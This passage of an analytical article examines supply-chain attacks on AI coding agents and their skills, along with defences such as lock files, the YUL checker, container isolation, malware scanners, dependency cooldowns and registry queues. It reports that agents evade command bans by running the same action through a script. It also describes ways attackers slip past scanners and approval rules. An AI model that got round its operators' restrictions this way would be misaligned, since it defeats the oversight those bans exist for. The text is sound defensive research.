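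Approving a package by name alone doesn't cover versions published later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a skill's script requests a dependency without specifying a version. During the review, the dependency is harmless or doesn't exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the skill fetches that version the next time it runs, although nobody has changed the skill's files.

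A lock file prevents this, and it usually records a hash of each file as well as the package version. But it can't protect an agent that adds a new package, and it keeps vulnerable versions in place until someone updates it.

Microsoft's Agent Package Manager provides lock files for skills and other agent resources. *Early Adoption, Use, and Maintenance of the Agent Package Manager* (Lapprakobkit, Tokumasu and colleagues, 2026) found 126 public GitHub repositories using the tool by June 2026. In 78 of them, developers still maintained other agent files by hand, so the lock file covered only some of the text that agents read.

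Sharma and colleagues designed YUL to read a dependency list before the harness saves it. YUL blocks outdated dependencies, so it works against old vulnerabilities, and it rejects packages that don't exist. It also checks each new attempt.

In the tests described earlier, YUL corrected 91 of 96 outdated runs. Of the other five, two used a format that YUL couldn't read, two ended with DeepSeek rejecting the message as untrustworthy, and one deliberately used an old version for compatibility. For GitHub Actions, YUL suggests a commit hash instead of a label such as v4, so an attacker who later moves the label can't change what the project runs.

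YUL requires the latest release even when it contains malicious code. A safer rule might require the newest version that has been out for at least a day, with an exception for security fixes. Bagmar and Saraf's hook is less strict because it allows old versions with no known flaws. If a version does have a known flaw, the hook suggests the lowest version with a fix.

### Leaving less to steal

npm's new default of blocking install scripts may delay malicious code by only seconds when an agent tests its work immediately, so it helps only if another check takes place in between.

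Isolation is meant to make malicious code useless to an attacker even when it runs. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes Terok, a free program that gives every task its own container, an environment separated from the rest of the computer. A firewall blocks outgoing connections that the user hasn't allowed. Passwords and access keys stay outside the container, and a proxy adds them to approved requests on the way out. The agent works on a copy of the project, and the user decides which changes to transfer to the original.

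An attacker with malware in such a container would have little to sell except the use of the computer, so V could fall from about $10 to a few cents.

Vyskočil and colleagues prefer isolation to approving each command because they expect most users to eventually choose "allow all". They also report that agents get around bans on particular commands, for example by doing the same thing through a script. They describe a design but don't test it against attacks. Malware could still send data through a permitted connection. A malicious dependency that the user overlooks in the agent's changes can also end up in the finished product and run on customers' machines, outside any container.

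### What malware scanners find

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, tested a scanner called SkillFortify on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. It found 250 of the malicious skills and raised no false alarms, for an F1 score of 96.15%. With so few harmless skills in the test, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 100 wrongly blocked skills in a registry of 10,000.

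SkillFortify combines a search for known patterns with an analysis of how information moves through a skill. The analysis found nothing that the pattern search had missed. Attackers can run a public scanner themselves and rewrite a skill until it passes. Bhardwaj quotes a warning from the documentation of Cisco's competing scanner that "no findings does not mean no risk".

### How long to wait

A waiting period makes an installer or update bot ignore versions younger than a set age. If a malicious version stays online for W hours and the user waits c hours, the exposure window shrinks from W to

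max(0, W − c)

A one-day wait therefore fully protects against a version that the registry removes after three hours. If the version stays online for 60 hours, it can still be installed during the last 36, and N falls by 40% if installs are spread evenly.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The study also covered 4,229 malicious npm versions listed in GitHub's advisory database.

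| Wait | Malicious versions avoided, out of 41 | Share of the 4,229 with an advisory by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% |

The advisory figures probably understate the protection, because advisories often appear after a registry has removed the package. But neither collection includes undiscovered attacks.

Most of the benefit of waiting comes from the first day. The five versions that a one-day wait failed to exclude came from two attacks, so the case for waiting a week instead of a day rests on very few examples. The removal time of one of the five is unknown, so the number of versions excluded doesn't reach 41 even with a 30-day wait.

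Others still recommend waiting a week. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks and estimated that a seven-day wait would reduce exposure by 80 to 90%. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* describes 12 hours as an aggressive minimum and warns that attackers may keep their malware dormant until the waiting period ends.

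### Current defaults

The update bot Renovate introduced a waiting period for new versions in 2019 because npm let publishers withdraw them within 72 hours, which could break projects that had already adopted them. Willison lists seven installers that added or extended a waiting-period setting between September 2025 and February 2026, including pnpm, pip and npm.

Few projects turned on Dependabot's cooldown setting, which delays updates, themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's update bot. By the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced the setting, 135 projects (9%) had adopted it, and none of these had abandoned it completely. The most common delay was seven days. Forty-three projects adopted the setting because an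 automated security tool had warned that it was missing.

In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot's version updates, which extended it to projects whose maintainers had never considered one. The wait applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so when an agent runs an install command, the installer needs a waiting period too.

pnpm has had a one-day wait by default since version 11, but Santos-Grueiro notes that it accepts a younger version if no older one fits the request. This makes the default much weaker against typosquatting and slopsquatting, because every version of a package created an hour ago is too young. If the user sets the wait explicitly, recent versions of pnpm refuse the package.

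### Security fixes that arrive late

Waiting also delays fixes for known flaws. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and a commenter on Brockmeier's article argues that language models have made this much quicker.

Another commenter suggests that attackers may find it uneconomic to probe more than 1% of websites a day for a given flaw. At that rate, a vulnerable site has a 1% chance of being probed during a one-day wait and a 6.8% chance during a seven-day wait. But a prominent company would probably be among the first targets, and some flaws let malware spread to every exposed machine within minutes.

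Many projects are slow to install fixes anyway. *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (2025) found that 72.67% of the packages it studied had adopted the fix for a critical flaw in the Java package Log4j within three months. A week's delay makes little difference to packages that take more than three months to update, but it matters to those that would have updated the same day.

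An installer could let a security fix skip the wait only if an independent advisory names the fixed version. A publisher's own "urgent" label wouldn't be enough, because a thief with a stolen account could add one too. Attackers can also report flaws, but doing so would draw attention to the malicious version.

### Refusing a version with weaker evidence

pnpm also has an optional rule that refuses a version with weaker publishing evidence than an earlier one, such as a missing provenance attestation. Santos-Grueiro found that it would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious versions. These included all five that a one-day wait failed to exclude, although in those cases the study inferred that the evidence was missing. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence of their own.

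The rule also blocks legitimate software. With pnpm 10.29.3, it stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones from installing. One version of semver caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. A maintainer had published it by hand to fix a security flaw in an older series, so it lacked the evidence that newer versions carried.

Users have to exempt such cases from the rule, and a broad exemption can undo the protection. For example, the rule blocked axios 0.30.3, a genuine version. Users who responded by exempting the whole package would also have allowed the attacker's version, 0.30.4. Santos-Grueiro found 290 repositories that exempted entire packages from the rule.

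### If everyone waits

Waiting to install new releases seems to depend on other people installing the malware first. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects that this makes unpaid testers of the people who don't wait. If everyone waited, the malware might go unnoticed until the waiting period ended.

Woodruff replies that security companies earn money by finding malware quickly and don't wait to examine new versions. And some users will always install updates immediately.

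The disagreement depends on how many attacks scanners and researchers discover without a victim's help. If they find 60% of malicious versions within a day, a universal one-day wait would stop 60% of attacks. The other 40% would start a day later and reach just as many machines. Someone who waits while others install immediately gets better protection, about 88% in Santos-Grueiro's replay, because victims among those others help to discover the malware. That replay doesn't separate discoveries by scanners from discoveries by victims, so it can't predict the effect of a universal wait.

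If every update bot waited exactly 24 hours before accepting a new version, malware that went undetected during that time would reach all of them at about the same time. Spreading the waits between one and seven days would give the first victims a chance to warn the rest.

### What registries can do

Paterson would rather have registries hold back new versions themselves. Publishers would upload a version to a queue, where scanners and volunteers could examine it before the registry offered it to everyone. The registry would also notify all the package's maintainers, who might notice that none of them had uploaded it. The Linux distribution Debian already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition.

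A queue protects people who have never heard of waiting periods, but it slows down honest publishers. One commenter on Brockmeier's article notes that a developer who maintains a chain of three or four packages might have to wait for each in turn. Another suggests giving the new version immediately to anyone who requests it by its exact number. Agents would then need a rule against requesting an exact version merely because of an instruction in a README. Woodruff agrees that queues would be better than individual waits but thinks it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it.

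npm and Rust's registry, crates.io, also let maintainers block uploads to a package that are made with a token. In Santos-Grueiro's replay, this setting would have stopped the 20 malicious versions published with a stolen token alone, but none of the 21 published from an account the attacker had taken over.

Protecting download counts would make them more expensive to fake. If ClawHub counted only one download of each skill per account, and attackers had to pay $2.07 per account, the price one seller charged for old GitHub accounts, Silverfort's 20,000 fake downloads would have cost about $41,000. The cost would be lower if attackers could create accounts for free or reuse them to promote several skills.

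If a registry stopped ranking skills by raw downloads, faking downloads would no longer move a skill up the list. But a ranking based only on matching text is easier to flood with new entries. Limiting how many results one publisher can have would help against careless attackers, though FakeGit's operators already used nearly one profile per project. Nobody seems to have tested which ranking leads agents to the fewest malicious packages.

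Reserving the names that models most often invent has a more predictable effect. Repeating Churilov's $1,160 search four times a year would cost a registry $4,640. The registry would also need time to review the names and handle complaints from honest developers who wanted them.

Bagmar and Saraf also recommend that registries offer a reputation service that agents can query before installing a package, similar to the lists browsers use to block dangerous websites. If its scores relied on stars and downloads, though, attackers could game them too.

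### Who pays and who is liable

There are far fewer registry operators than developers, so a central check takes much less work in total. If a million developers each spent ten minutes setting up a waiting period, that would take about 167,000 hours. But a registry that builds the same protection has to do the work itself, while most of the benefit goes to its users.

Security companies already pay for much of the scanning and recover the cost from their customers. Anyone who waits to install a new version benefits for free. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues for combining short waits with a service that quarantines suspicious versions. Sonatype sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but waiting does work only as long as somebody pays for the scanning.

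Open source licences usually disclaim liability, so a company harmed by a malicious package can rarely recover its losses from the maintainers. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main obligations apply from December 2027, requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, including open source ones. That puts pressure on the company selling the finished product, but the maker of the harness usually decides which checks an agent runs by default and could protect many companies at once.

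### One check for everybody

A check that many companies share is also an attractive target. *Dependency cooldowns*, an article on Christian Schneider's website, describes a March 2026 attack on Trivy, a popular security scanner, as the suspected cause of a later attack on the Python package LiteLLM. Automated builds often give scanners access to a company's code and credentials, so a compromised scanner can do more damage than most of the packages it examines.

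Attackers can also privately test their malware against a shared check. If each new variant has a 10% chance of passing, an attacker needs ten attempts on average to find one that gets past the check everywhere it is used. Adding a second, independent check with the same pass rate would raise the average to 100 attempts. Adding a second product that uses the same malware list as the first would provide much less protection.

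A mistake in a shared check can cause trouble even without an attacker, as it did when a check blocked the semver fix. Users who can't install legitimate software may turn the whole check off, so the check needs a way to approve one exact version without weakening the rule for others.

The check itself should run without credentials or unnecessary internet access, and harnesses should verify the hash of each new version of its program. Its list of known malware has to update within minutes to be useful, but updates to its code can wait a few days, like those for any other dependency.
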